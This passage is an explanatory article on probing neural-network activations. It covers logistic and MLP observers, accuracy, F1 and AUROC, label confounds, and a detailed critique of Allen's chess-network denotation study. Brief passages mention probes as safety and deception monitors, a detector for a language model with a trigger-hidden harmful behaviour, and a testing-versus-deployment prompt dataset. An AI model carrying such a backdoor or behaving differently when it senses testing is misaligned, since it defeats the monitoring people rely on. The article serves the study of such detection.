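# Identifying which activations in a neural network denote a property

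## Activations, and why a second model is trained to read them

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, a sentence or a chess board, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. Although the network is trained for one task, its activations often also carry information about properties of the input that it wasn't trained to report. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, want to know which activations indicate which properties.

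Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, studied a network that picks chess moves. The network receives a board and outputs the square of the piece to move next. It is not trained on whether white is ahead in material, meaning that white's remaining pieces have the greater total value. To test whether this can still be predicted from the network's activations, Allen recorded them for many boards, labelled each board by who was ahead, and trained a second model to predict the label from the activations alone. The network under study is the object model and the second model is the observer model. If the observer predicts the label well enough, Allen counts the activations it used as denoting the property. Most researchers call the observer a "probe" and the practice "probing".

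### Neurons, layers and token positions

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for those inputs. In many networks the function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −0.5 and a bias of −1. For the inputs 1 and 3, the sum is 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the activation is 0. For the inputs 1 and 1, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. A ReLU neuron counts as active when its activation is above zero, so this one is active only for the second pair. The weights and bias stay fixed after training, but the activation changes with the inputs.

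Neurons come in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Allen's chess network has three layers of 128 ReLU neurons, then an output layer with one number for each of the 64 squares. Each board therefore produces 3 × 128 = 384 activations before the output, and an observer that reads all of them takes them as a list. Allen uses "position" to mean one place in the object model where an activation can be read, such as the fortieth neuron of the second layer, rather than an arrangement of chess pieces.

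Most current language models are transformers, and there the bookkeeping is a little different. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a separate list of numbers for each. To locate an activation one has to give the layer and also the token position, the token's place in the text. The list that runs through all the layers at one token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

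$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other token positions, and adding it to the stream gives $h'_\ell$. The last term is the output of a small network that works on each token position separately. The stream at any layer is therefore the token's starting representation plus everything the layers so far have added.

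Observers for language models often read the residual stream, but there is no agreed layer or token position at which to read it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts from the prompt alone whether a model will solve a problem, and searches for a good observer across different layers and several token positions at the end of the prompt. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) instead averages the activations over tokens, and for some observers over layers too. Values in the residual stream can be negative, and zero does not separate active from inactive, so the ReLU sense of "active" does not apply to them.

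### Reading activations by hand

The obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to look at its activations on different inputs. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, did this with recurrent networks, which read a text one symbol at a time and carry a set of values from each step to the next. They trained the networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code, then coloured the text by the value of a single memory cell. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and fell until the line ended. Another cell switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for up to about 230 characters, although the training signal could not directly pick up dependencies longer than 100 characters.

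These finds are impressive, but they are the cells that happened to make sense to a person. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool for this kind of inspection, yet still reports that researchers had found "significant noise" alongside the interpretable patterns. Allen objects that the work takes a lot of human time and that the patterns people find are subjective.

Plotting activations can be inconclusive even for a very small network. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained a recurrent network with just fifteen hidden units to work out bracketed sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)), symbol by symbol. They plotted all fifteen units for three inputs. Two units changed sharply whenever the calculation switched between adding and subtracting,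 but the output layer gave almost no weight to one of them. Another unit seemed to respond to minus signs and also do other things. They could not tell from the plots whether the network was really computing the switch.

With thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of inputs, nobody can look at all the plots. Even looking at them all would not be enough. Several neurons may carry a piece of information jointly, so that no single neuron's plot shows it, and a single neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for such "polysemantic" neurons, which occur in biological brains as well as in artificial networks.

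### Training a classifier to do the reading

Hupkes and colleagues reasoned that if a network keeps track of some quantity, it should be possible to extract that quantity from its internal values. So they described two ways the network might evaluate an arithmetic expression. It might finish each bracket separately and store the intermediate results, or it might keep one running total for the whole expression. The two methods require the network to hold different values at a given moment. After the word "three" in (five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)), the first method requires the value of the current bracket, −1, and the second requires the running total, 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

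They then trained simple linear models, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict each of these quantities from the fifteen activations at every step. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions of the running total had a correlation of 0.95 with the correct values, against 0.52 for the bracket-by-bracket results. A classifier for the switch between adding and subtracting was right in 98 to 100 percent of cases for expressions of up to five numbers, and in 93 percent for nine. That is a much better answer than the plots gave, though not a perfectly clean one. The running-total classifiers did badly on expressions whose brackets pile up on the right, so the network follows that method only roughly. (Whether a network goes on to use what a classifier can extract is a separate problem.)

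*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language system. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the method to image recognition and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, probes trained to identify the object in a picture had an error of 99 percent at the input and 31 percent at the last block of layers. Over the following years the method became a standard tool for studying language models, and more recently developers have used it outside research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a diagnostic technique that developers have turned into a safety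 monitor, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) lists uses from detecting deception to monitoring live products for misuse.

Asking a language model whether its input has a property is no substitute for reading its activations. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) compared the two methods on five models, using the question of whether a piece of code is insecure. The models' yes-or-no answers were right 49 to 52 percent of the time, about as often as guessing. Probes on the same models' activations were right 72 to 77 percent of the time. The test set had only 152 samples, and the comparison favours the probes, which had trained on labelled code of the same kind, but a gap of more than 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

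### How an observer learns, and how to test it

Supervised training starts from examples with known answers, called labels, and adjusts a model's weights to reduce the error between its predictions and the labels. For an observer, each example is a list of activations, and the label records whether the input has the property. Only the observer's weights change. Alain and Bengio insist on this and block the error signal from flowing back into the object model, because training the observer should not alter the model it measures.

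Success on the training examples proves very little. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), an observer takes a language model's residual stream just before the response begins and predicts how the model will respond to a prompt that sets values against each other. There are 100 prompts and 8,192 numbers for each. With 8,192 adjustable weights and only 100 labels to match, the observer will fit the examples perfectly even if the activations contain nothing relevant. Researchers therefore measure performance on test data not used in training. When examples are scarce, they use cross-validation, which means splitting the data into, say, five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has served as the test.

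The most common observer is logistic regression. It gives every activation $a_i$ a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and a bias $b$, and squeezes the total $s$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$s = w_1a_1 + \dots + w_na_n + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The value $p$ estimates the probability that the input has the property. Suppose an observer reads two neurons, with weights 1.5 and −1 and a bias of −1. If their activations are 2 and 0, then $s = 2$ and $p$ is about 0.88. With a cut-off of 0.5, the observer classifies the input as having the property.

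Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so it compares a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, puts one or more layers of neurons between the activations and the answer, so it can detect combinations that a weighted sum misses. For example, a small MLP can correctly classify every case of a property that is present exactly when one of two neurons is active but not both, which no linear classifier can do. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* tests both kinds of classifier for identifying the important steps in a model's reasoning. Small transformers trained as observers on the same task did worse than either and took far more resources to train.

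### Measures of performance

Suppose the property is "white is in check", and the test data contain 1,000 boards, 50 of them with white in check. The observer labels 40 boards as positive. White is in check on 30 of these (true positives) but not on the other 10 (false positives). The observer labels the remaining 960 boards as negative. White is in check on 20 of these (false negatives) but not on the other 940 (true negatives).

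| Measure | What it is | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all boards with the right answer | (30 + 940) / 1,000 | 0.97 |
| Precision | share of yes answers that are right | 30 / 40 | 0.75 |
| Recall | share of real checks that get a yes | 30 / 50 | 0.60 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | share of boards without check that get a yes | 10 / 950 | 0.011 |

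Accuracy is high here mainly because checks are rare, and 940 of the 970 correct answers are boards without a check. F1 is a good deal lower because it leaves those boards out. The gap can be far wider than this. One of Allen's observers for the same property had an accuracy of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.09.

All five figures depend on the cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the observer catches more checks but usually raises more false alarms. The AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", doesn't require choosing a cut-off. It is the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. It also equals the share of pairs, one input with the property and one without, in which the input with the property gets the higher score. Suppose two boards with check get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three boards without check get 0.6, 0.3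 and 0.1. Of the six pairs, only 0.4 against 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering gives 1.

A detector's AUROC doesn't show where to put the cut-off. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and others on a language model with a harmful behaviour hidden behind a trigger, in which a linear detector reached an AUROC of more than 99 percent. Inputs with the trigger almost always scored higher than inputs without it, but anyone using the detector to flag inputs would still have to choose the score above which to flag them.

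## What counts as a property, and how the data are relabelled

All of these measures compare an observer's answers with labels, so someone first has to decide which inputs to label "yes". The rules of chess determine the label for "white is in check". But people can disagree about particular cases of "this text is about cooking" or "this answer is biased", and it is less clear what the activations would have to match.

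### A property as a set of inputs

Allen identifies a property with its extension, the set of things that have it. The idea comes from denotational semantics, a branch of computer science that assigns mathematical objects to programs as their meanings. Let $\Phi$ be the set of all inputs that the object model can receive. A property $\phi$ is any subset of $\Phi$, and an input $X$ has the property if $X \in \phi$. For example, the property "White is in check" is the set of boards on which White is in check.

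Two descriptions of the same set therefore describe one property. For a network that receives pictures of triangles, "has three equal sides" and "has three equal angles" are the same property. Arbitrary sets count as properties too. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to divide just 20 boards into yes and no, and nearly all of them are uninteresting. The definition doesn't exclude them, so the researcher has to choose a property worth asking about.

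Most of the trouble with labels arises because the property is defined as a subset of $\Phi$, while nobody can record activations for all of $\Phi$. For example, Allen's boards come from expert human games, but the grid of numbers that encodes them could also encode a board with nine white kings.

### Relabelling step by step

Relabelling turns an ordinary dataset into training material for an observer:

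1. Train the object model as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Run each input through it and record the activations at the chosen positions. Allen calls any set of positions a silhouette, whether it contains one neuron or all 384.
3. Discard the old label and the input itself.
4. Attach the label 1 if the input belongs to $\phi$, and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Split the result into training, validation and test data.

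Here is an invented example with a silhouette of two neurons. The observer's dataset consists of the second and last columns.

| Board | Activations | Old label (square to move from) | New label (white is ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0, 1.7 | e2 | 1 |
| B | 0.4, 0.0 | g1 | 0 |
| C | 0.9, 2.1 | d4 | 1 |
| D | 0.4, 0.0 | e2 | 1 |

Boards B and D produce the same activations but have different labels. Any observer gives them the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. If a silhouette doesn't distinguish inputs that differ in the property, this limits how well any observer can do. (Allen's informal description would label a list of activations by whether some input with the property produces it, which would make B positive as well. The formal definition labels by the input, as here.)

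For chess, a short program computes the new labels, so Allen could use the same recordings for several properties and change only the labels. The recordings come from 211,196 boards that the object model had not trained on. Allen says the observers' training and test examples both came from these boards, but doesn't explain how the two were kept apart. For text there is usually no such program, so the labels come from human judgement, from where the text was collected, or from how a researcher worded the prompt. Each of these can introduce a second property along with the intended one.

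### Two properties with the same labels

Suppose a researcher looks for activations that denote "is about cooking" using 1,000 recipes and 1,000 football reports. Every recipe contains a word like "oven" or "simmer", and no football report does. "Is about cooking" and "contains a cooking word" are different subsets of $\Phi$, since a text can describe a meal without any of these words, but they contain the same 1,000 texts from this dataset. The relabelled datasets are therefore identical, and a silhouette denotes the topic with threshold $t$ exactly when it denotes the vocabulary with threshold $t$. Using a more powerful observer or reading more neurons would not distinguish the two properties on this dataset.

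The two properties don't have to coincide perfectly for this to matter. If their labels differ on a share $\delta$ of the inputs, then the accuracy of any observer $O$ for one is within $\delta$ of its accuracy for the other:

$$|\mathrm{acc}_\phi(O) - \mathrm{acc}_\psi(O)| \le \delta$$

The observer can be right about topic and wrong about vocabulary, or the reverse, only on texts where the two labels differ. If the labels agree on 97 percent of the texts, an observer that perfectly detects cooking words and nothing else has an accuracy of 0.97 for topic.

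Published datasets have this problem. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. WikiMIA, a common test set for this task, takes its positive examples from Wikipedia text written before the model's training data ends and its negative examples from later text. A classifier that didn't use the model separated the positive and negative examples with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of about 0.86, because older and newer articles differ in topic and vocabulary.

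Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found an even closer match between label and format in a set of 400 prompts labelled "testing" or "deployment". The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" pointed to testing, and "write" and "message" to deployment. A probe could therefore score very well on this set by detecting multiple-choice questions.

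### The horse and the cow at night

A neuron in an image network might fire for horses and also for cows at night. Either it denotes "horse" and its response to the cow is an error, or it denotes "horse or cow at night" and the response is correct. Philosophers of mind, including Jerry Fodor, have long discussed how to decide between such interpretations, which they call the disjunction problem.

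Suppose there are 1,000 test pictures, 200 of horses, 20 of cows at night and 780 of other things, and the neuron fires only for the horses and the cows at night, and for all of them. An observer that answers yes exactly when the neuron fires has an accuracy of 0.98 for "horse" and 1.00 for "horse or cow at night". By Allen's definition, the neuron denotes "horse" at any threshold below 0.98 and "horse or cow at night" at any threshold below 1. If the test set had no cows at night, the two properties would apply to the same pictures and their scores would be equal.

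The argument for the disjunction "horse or cow at night" is that it best fits when the neuron activates. The activation is related to cows at night in the same way as to horses, and nothing in it marks either one as an error. A network also doesn't need each neuron to have a simple meaning. It could recognise horses perfectly by combining several polysemantic neurons, as long as only horses activate all of them. On this view, calling the neuron mistaken only means that a person expected a simpler label.

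The argument that the neuron makes a mistake when it fires for a cow depends on the neuron's function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. So a heart malfunctions if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps silently. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers apply the same reasoning to representations. If training shaped the neuron because firing for horses reduced the network's error, then its function is to indicate horses, and it malfunctions when it fires for a cow. This explains how a representation can be wrong, which correlation alone can't do.

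The training history may not settle what the neuron's function is. If the training data contained no cows at night, the properties "horse" and "horse or cow at night" coincide on the training set, so firing for either would have reduced the error equally. This is the same problem as with the recipes. What the rest of the network does when the neuron fires is more informative. If the network's task is to restore blurred pictures and it gives the cow a mane, there is good reason to call this a mistake, but much less if the output suits a dark cow as well as a horse. Relabelling doesn't collect this kind of evidence, and under Allen's definition an activation can only fail to match the label that somebody chose.

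### Making the properties come apart

When two properties coincide in the data, the direct remedy is to add inputs on which they differ. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, did this for moral content. A standard dataset has pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", and a classifier given only the words labels 86 percent of such sentences correctly. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 pairs that keep the verb and change one or two milder words. In one pair, a girl lies to her parents either to "protect" her younger brother or to "humiliate" him. The pairs exclude 47 strongly loaded words such as "murder", and the two sentences in each pair share at least 60 percent of their content words. With these pairs, the words-only classifier's accuracy fell to 63 percent.

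That is still above chance, because a classifier can learn the label from a changed word that appears in both the training and the test data. Researchers can prevent this by splitting the data by groups of examples rather than single examples. The 200 pairs use four constructions, in which the moral difference depends on the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained on three constructions and tested on the fourth, which shares almost none of the changed words. On OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, the probe averaged 0.848 accuracy on the held-out construction, against 0.598 for the words-only classifier. On the same model before any training, the probe reached only 0.55.

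So the probe isn't just recognising particular words, but the split doesn't establish Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion that the model reads moral value from context. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are pleasant words, and "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are unpleasant ones. A words-only classifier that wasn't trained on "safe" can't connect it with "protect", but a trained language model's activations for the two words may well be similar, so the probe could succeed by detecting how pleasant single words are. Holding out whole words, a control that Reblitz-Richardson describes but doesn't run, would have the same weakness. Pairs in which the pleasant word makes the act worse, such as lying to protect a thief, would be a better test.

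Braun tried to correct for the unwanted properties by measuring them. A "nuisance" classifier gets everything that might separate the two sets of texts without any memory of them. That includes the average of the token embeddings before any layer has processed them, short sequences of characters, surface statistics such as length, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text. The natural next step is to subtract its balanced accuracy from the probe's at each layer $\ell$:

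$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}_{\mathrm{nuis}}$$

This works very badly. Braun simulated data with no memorisation in them and tested whether the largest excess across all layers was significant. The test gave a false positive in 3 percent of runs with 96 nuisance features and in 98.8 percent with 1,200. A classifier with more features is harder to fit to a few hundred examples, so the nuisance classifier's accuracy dropped from 0.652 to 0.570 and the probe looked better by comparison. Adding more controls would therefore have made a researcher more likely to report memorisation that wasn't there.

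Braun's replacement compares layers with each other. If the weights $w_\ell$ sum to zero, the nuisance term cancels:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell(\mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}_{\mathrm{nuis}}) = \sum_\ell w_\ell \mathrm{BA}_\ell$$

However, surface differences are also easier to read at some layers than at others, so this contrast needs a further correction, which turned out to be noisy. Braun applied the method to a model that Oren and colleagues had deliberately trained on known test items. One result was significant, with $p = 0.0075$, but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for the correction's uncertainty. The result was already suspicious because it came from items repeated 7 times, while items repeated 50 times gave no significant result.

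## The definition of denotation and its first test on chess positions

Using the new input labels, Allen defines exactly when a set of activations denotes a property (Definition 2.1), then applies the definition to the chess network. The definition permits more than one might expect, which affects how much the chess results establish.

### Definition 2.1

Let $D$ be a dataset of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_m$ with their original labels, and let $F$ be a training procedure. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce different models, and $F(D)$ is the set of all models that training on $D$ could produce. The object model $M$ is one of them. Write $G(M, X_k)$ for the activations that $M$ computes for the input $X_k$, and $G(M, X_k)|_S$ for the activations at the positions in a silhouette $S$. The relabelled dataset for a property $\phi$ is then

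$$E = \{(G(M, X_k)|_S,\ \ell_k)\}_{k=1}^{m}, \qquad \ell_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } X_k \in \phi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The silhouette $S$ denotes $\phi$ with threshold $t$ if

$$\text{there is an observer } O \in F(E) \text{ such that } \mathrm{perf}(O) > t$$

In words, training on those activations alone can produce an observer whose performance at predicting the property is above $t$. (Allen uses the letter $F$ for both kinds of training, although the object model and the observer can be quite different networks.)

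The claim "these neurons denote check" has no content without a threshold. Every observer performs better than some number, so every silhouette denotes every property with a low enough threshold. A silhouette that denotes a property with threshold 0.9 also denotes it with threshold 0.8. Because the inequality is strict, a perfect observer with an accuracy of 1 gives denotation with every threshold below 1 (full denotation, for short), but not with threshold 1.

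### Four inputs and three neurons

Suppose an object model has three neurons, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and can receive only four inputs, all equally frequent. The property is "$c$ is 1".

| Input | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Has the property? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The silhouette $\{c\}$ fully denotes the property by simple denotation. The observer for simple denotation is an and-gate, which outputs yes when every neuron in the silhouette is active and no otherwise. Here it checks only $c$, and its output is correct for all four inputs.

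Neuron $a$ by itself does not help an observer predict the property. It is 0 for inputs 1 and 2 and 1 for inputs 3 and 4, and one input in each pair has the property. Whatever the observer answers for each value of $a$, it is right for two of the four inputs. The same is true of $b$. Together, however, $a$ and $b$ determine the property exactly. Neuron $c$ is 1 when exactly one of the other two is 1, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). So $\{a, b\}$ denotes the property fully if the observer is, say, a small MLP.

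No linear observer can match this. It would need weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ and a bias $\beta$ that satisfy four conditions, one for each input:

$$\beta \le 0, \qquad w_b + \beta > 0, \qquad w_a + \beta > 0, \qquad w_a + w_b + \beta \le 0$$

Adding the two conditions for the positive inputs gives $w_a + w_b + 2\beta > 0$. Adding the two for the negative inputs gives $w_a + w_b + 2\beta \le 0$, which contradicts the first inequality. A linear classifier can therefore get at most three of the four inputs right, for example by answering yes whenever $a + b$ is above 0.5, which is wrong only for input 4.

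So one might expect $\{a, b\}$ to denote the property linearly with any threshold below 0.75. But the definition only counts observers that training can produce, and logistic regression doesn't produce this one. On these four inputs, its training error is lowest when both weights and the bias are zero, and then it gives every input a probability of 0.5. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in practice. Linear probes trained on an XOR property had an average score of 0.501 over five runs, which is chance. Quadratic probes, which can also use products of pairs of activations, scored 1.000. (In the example above, the product is all that is missing, since $c = a + b - 2ab$.)

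The example also shows that a silhouette can fully denote two properties without fully denoting a combination of them. The silhouette $\{a, b\}$ fully linearly denotes "$a$ is 1" and "$b$ is 1", but not "exactly one of them is 1". *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* found this pattern in two small language models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. Probes for the component properties had an AUROC of 1.000 at every layer tested, but predicting the XOR of two of these properties from the probes' scores required a quadratic probe.

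### Adding a position to the silhouette

Here is the number of correct answers out of four for different silhouettes and kinds of observer:

| Silhouette | And-gate | Best linear observer | Best observer of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $\{a\}$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $\{c\}$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $\{a, b\}$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $\{a, c\}$ | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| $\{a, b, c\}$ | 2 | 4 | 4 |

In the last two columns, the number never falls when the silhouette grows, because a linear observer on $\{a, c\}$ can give $a$ a weight of zero and do whatever it could with $c$ alone. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, prove the general result for log loss, a measure that penalises an observer for giving the correct label a low probability. The observers that can use a new position include those that ignore it, so adding the position can't raise the lowest loss. The same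 reasoning works for accuracy and F1. So if any part of a network denotes a property, the whole network does too, with the same threshold and the same kind of observer. A claim about all 384 activations of the chess network is therefore weaker than a claim about two of them.

This holds for the best observer of its kind, but training doesn't always find that observer. With limited data, extra inputs can make a trained observer worse, as happened when Braun's nuisance classifier received more features.

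An and-gate's output depends on every neuron in its silhouette. With $\{a, c\}$ it outputs yes only for input 3, so it gets input 2 wrong and has three correct answers instead of four. With all three neurons it always outputs no, because no input activates all of them. Hewitt and colleagues give another example, an MLP whose first layer has fixed random weights. That layer mixes the inputs, so later layers can't simply discard one of them.

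*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) calls the freedom to disregard an input "optional ignorance". The paper proves that for observers without it, an extra variable can make prediction worse, and an unrelated variable can seem to help. Both can happen with and-gates. Suppose 5 percent of inputs have a property. An and-gate with no neurons always outputs yes, so its accuracy is 0.05. Adding a neuron that fires at random for half of the inputs raises the accuracy to 0.50, although the neuron is unrelated to the property.

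And-gates also can't use a neuron's inactivity as evidence. If the property in the example were "$c$ is 0", the and-gate on $\{c\}$ would be wrong for all four inputs, but a linear observer would be right for all four because it can give $c$ a negative weight.

### What the definition leaves open

Allen deliberately leaves the performance measure abstract, since the best choice depends on the context. But the choice can decide whether a silhouette denotes a property. Take the observer from the earlier example that found 30 of the 50 boards with white in check and raised 10 false alarms. Its F1 for "white is in check" is 0.67. Now relabel the same boards by "white is not in check" and reverse all its answers. It makes exactly the same mistakes, but its F1 is

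$$\frac{2 \times 940}{2 \times 940 + 20 + 10} = 0.98$$

Accuracy is 0.97 in both cases. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) point out in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that this asymmetry in F1 can be arbitrarily large. With F1 and a threshold of 0.9, these activations would denote the absence of check but not its presence, even though anyone who knows whether one holds also knows whether the other does.

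The definition also doesn't specify which data to measure performance on. It mentions only the relabelled dataset $E$, from which the observer learns. If performance is measured on $E$, an observer can get a perfect score by memorising the examples, as long as no two inputs with different labels produce the same activations. In the chess experiment, one observer's accuracy for material advantage was 0.99 on its training data and 0.81 on test data. With a threshold of 0.9, the activations would denote material advantage if training accuracy were used, but not if test accuracy were used.

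Finally, only one observer in $F(E)$ has to exceed the threshold, and a researcher may try any number of training runs. If an observer guesses at random on a test set of 100 inputs, half of them with the property, it has about a 3 percent chance of getting at least 60 right. In 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one does so is about 94 percent. This is a serious problem for small test sets but negligible for tens of thousands of boards, where the accuracy of random guessing almost never differs from 50 percent by more than a percentage point or two.

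### The chess experiment

Allen took the boards from the datasets of DeepIntuit, an open-source chess engine. Each board is an 8 × 8 × 6 grid of numbers, with one 8 × 8 layer for each type of piece. A white piece is 1, a black piece is −1 and an empty square is 0. When black was to move, Allen flipped the board and swapped the colours, so "white" always means the player about to move.

The object model trained on 633,586 of these boards. It picked the piece that the human player moved on 40 percent of its training boards and 37 percent of the test boards. This is much better than chance, though not strong chess. Choosing at random among White's 16 pieces on a full board would be right about 6 percent of the time. Stronger programs also search through possible continuations, but Allen preferred a network that answers in one pass, because everything it has learned must then be in its weights.

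Allen tested three properties:

- White has a material advantage according to the standard values of the pieces. The base rate, the share of boards with the property, is 0.76.
- White is in check, with a base rate of 0.047.
- White has too little material left to win, for example only a king and a bishop. The base rate is 0.0006, or about 127 of the 211,196 boards. (The results list this property as "sufficient to win", but the base rate belongs to the opposite.)

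The base rate for material advantage, 0.76, is surprisingly high. White is whichever player is about to move, so white should be ahead about as often as behind, and therefore ahead on not much more than half of the boards. Allen doesn't state how boards with equal material are labelled. Counting them as "yes" would explain the high rate, but the property would then be "white is not behind". The rate could also be high because the dataset has more moves by winners than by losers.

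There were three observers for each property, each reading all 384 activations. The first was logistic regression, which tests for linear denotation. The second was an MLP with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. The third was a convolutional network, a type of network designed for images, which applies the same small filter at every place in a grid. It treated the activations as a picture three neurons high and 128 wide, and its filters covered three by three neurons at a time. This is an odd way to read the object model, because the order of neurons within a fully connected layer is arbitrary and neighbours have no special relation to each other. These are the results:

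| Property | Observer | Test accuracy | Test F1 | Training accuracy | Training F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material advantage | linear | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| | MLP | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| | convolutional | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| White in check | linear | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| | MLP | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| | convolutional | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Too little material to win | linear | 0.99 | 0.0014 | 0.99 | 0.0014 |
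| | MLP | 0.99 | 0.0012 | 0.99 | 0.0013 |
| | convolutional | 0.99 | 0.1310 | 1.00 | 0.0584 |

Allen concludes that even a linear model predicts material advantage with high accuracy, but that the other two properties are not well predicted, judging by their F1 scores. The convolutional observer performed best on all three properties, which Allen takes as evidence that the activations contain information about them that a linear observer can't extract.

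### Two neurons for material advantage

To find out which activations mattered, Allen drew the weights of each linear observer as a heat map, with one coloured cell for each of the 3 × 128 neurons. The weights varied widely, and the large ones were scattered across the network. The exception was the map for material advantage, where two neurons, in the second and third layers, had large weights and all the others had fairly small ones.

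A large weight doesn't guarantee a large influence, because a neuron contributes its weight multiplied by its activation. A weight of 10 on an activation that never exceeds 0.1 adds at most 1 to the sum, while a weight of 0.5 on an activation that reaches 20 can add 10. So Allen trained logistic regression on the activations of the two neurons alone. The F1 matched that of the linear observer with all 384 activations. Training on either neuron by itself gave the same F1. Allen concludes that the network contains at least two single neurons that each denote material advantage with threshold 0.86.

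If this is right, it is striking, because nobody trained the network to track material, yet a linear observer would get as much information about material from one neuron as from all 384.

### How often each neuron fires

With an and-gate observer, a single neuron fully denotes the set of boards on which it fires, so there is no need to choose a property first. Allen therefore ran the test boards through the object model and calculated the share of boards on which each neuron's activation was above zero.

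The median neuron fired on 71.6 percent of the boards, and only three of the 384 neurons fired on between 49 and 51 percent. Deeper layers had a higher median but also a higher proportion of neurons that fired on no board, which Allen calls annihilated neurons. The shares on the training boards were within half a percentage point of these, so the results aren't specific to one sample.

Silent neurons don't fully explain the rising median, because the neurons that remain active in deeper layers also fire more often. To test what the medians would be if those layers differed from the first only in how many neurons were silent, Allen silenced random neurons in the first layer until it had as many silent ones as the second layer, and then as many as the third. The medians were 0.67 and 0.63, lower than those observed in the second and third layers.

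Allen interprets this as a loss of information. A neuron's on-off state carries the most information, one bit, when the neuron fires on half of the boards. Neurons in deeper layers fire on a share of boards further from half. The suggested benefit is that a neuron that fires on, say, 95 percent of boards identifies the other 5 percent by not firing, so the network may be giving up general-purpose signals to recognise small, specialised groups of boards.

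The loss is smaller than it sounds for a typical neuron. At a firing share of 0.716, the on-off state still carries

$$-0.716\log_2 0.716 - 0.284\log_2 0.284 \approx 0.86 \text{ bits}$$

The next layer receives the activation itself, which can be 0.2 on one board and 7 on another, rather than just an on-off signal. The counts measure how often neurons fire, not how much information a layer passes on.

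### What an observer scores without reading anything

Two of the three properties are rare and the other is common, so an observer can do well on some measures without any information. Allen reports F1 alongside accuracy to control for this, but that doesn't work when the property is common. The following comparison uses only Allen's published base rates and does not appear in the paper.

Consider a constant observer that answers yes for every board. It finds every board with the property, so its recall is 1. The share of its yes answers that are right is just the base rate $p$, so its precision is $p$. Its F1 is therefore

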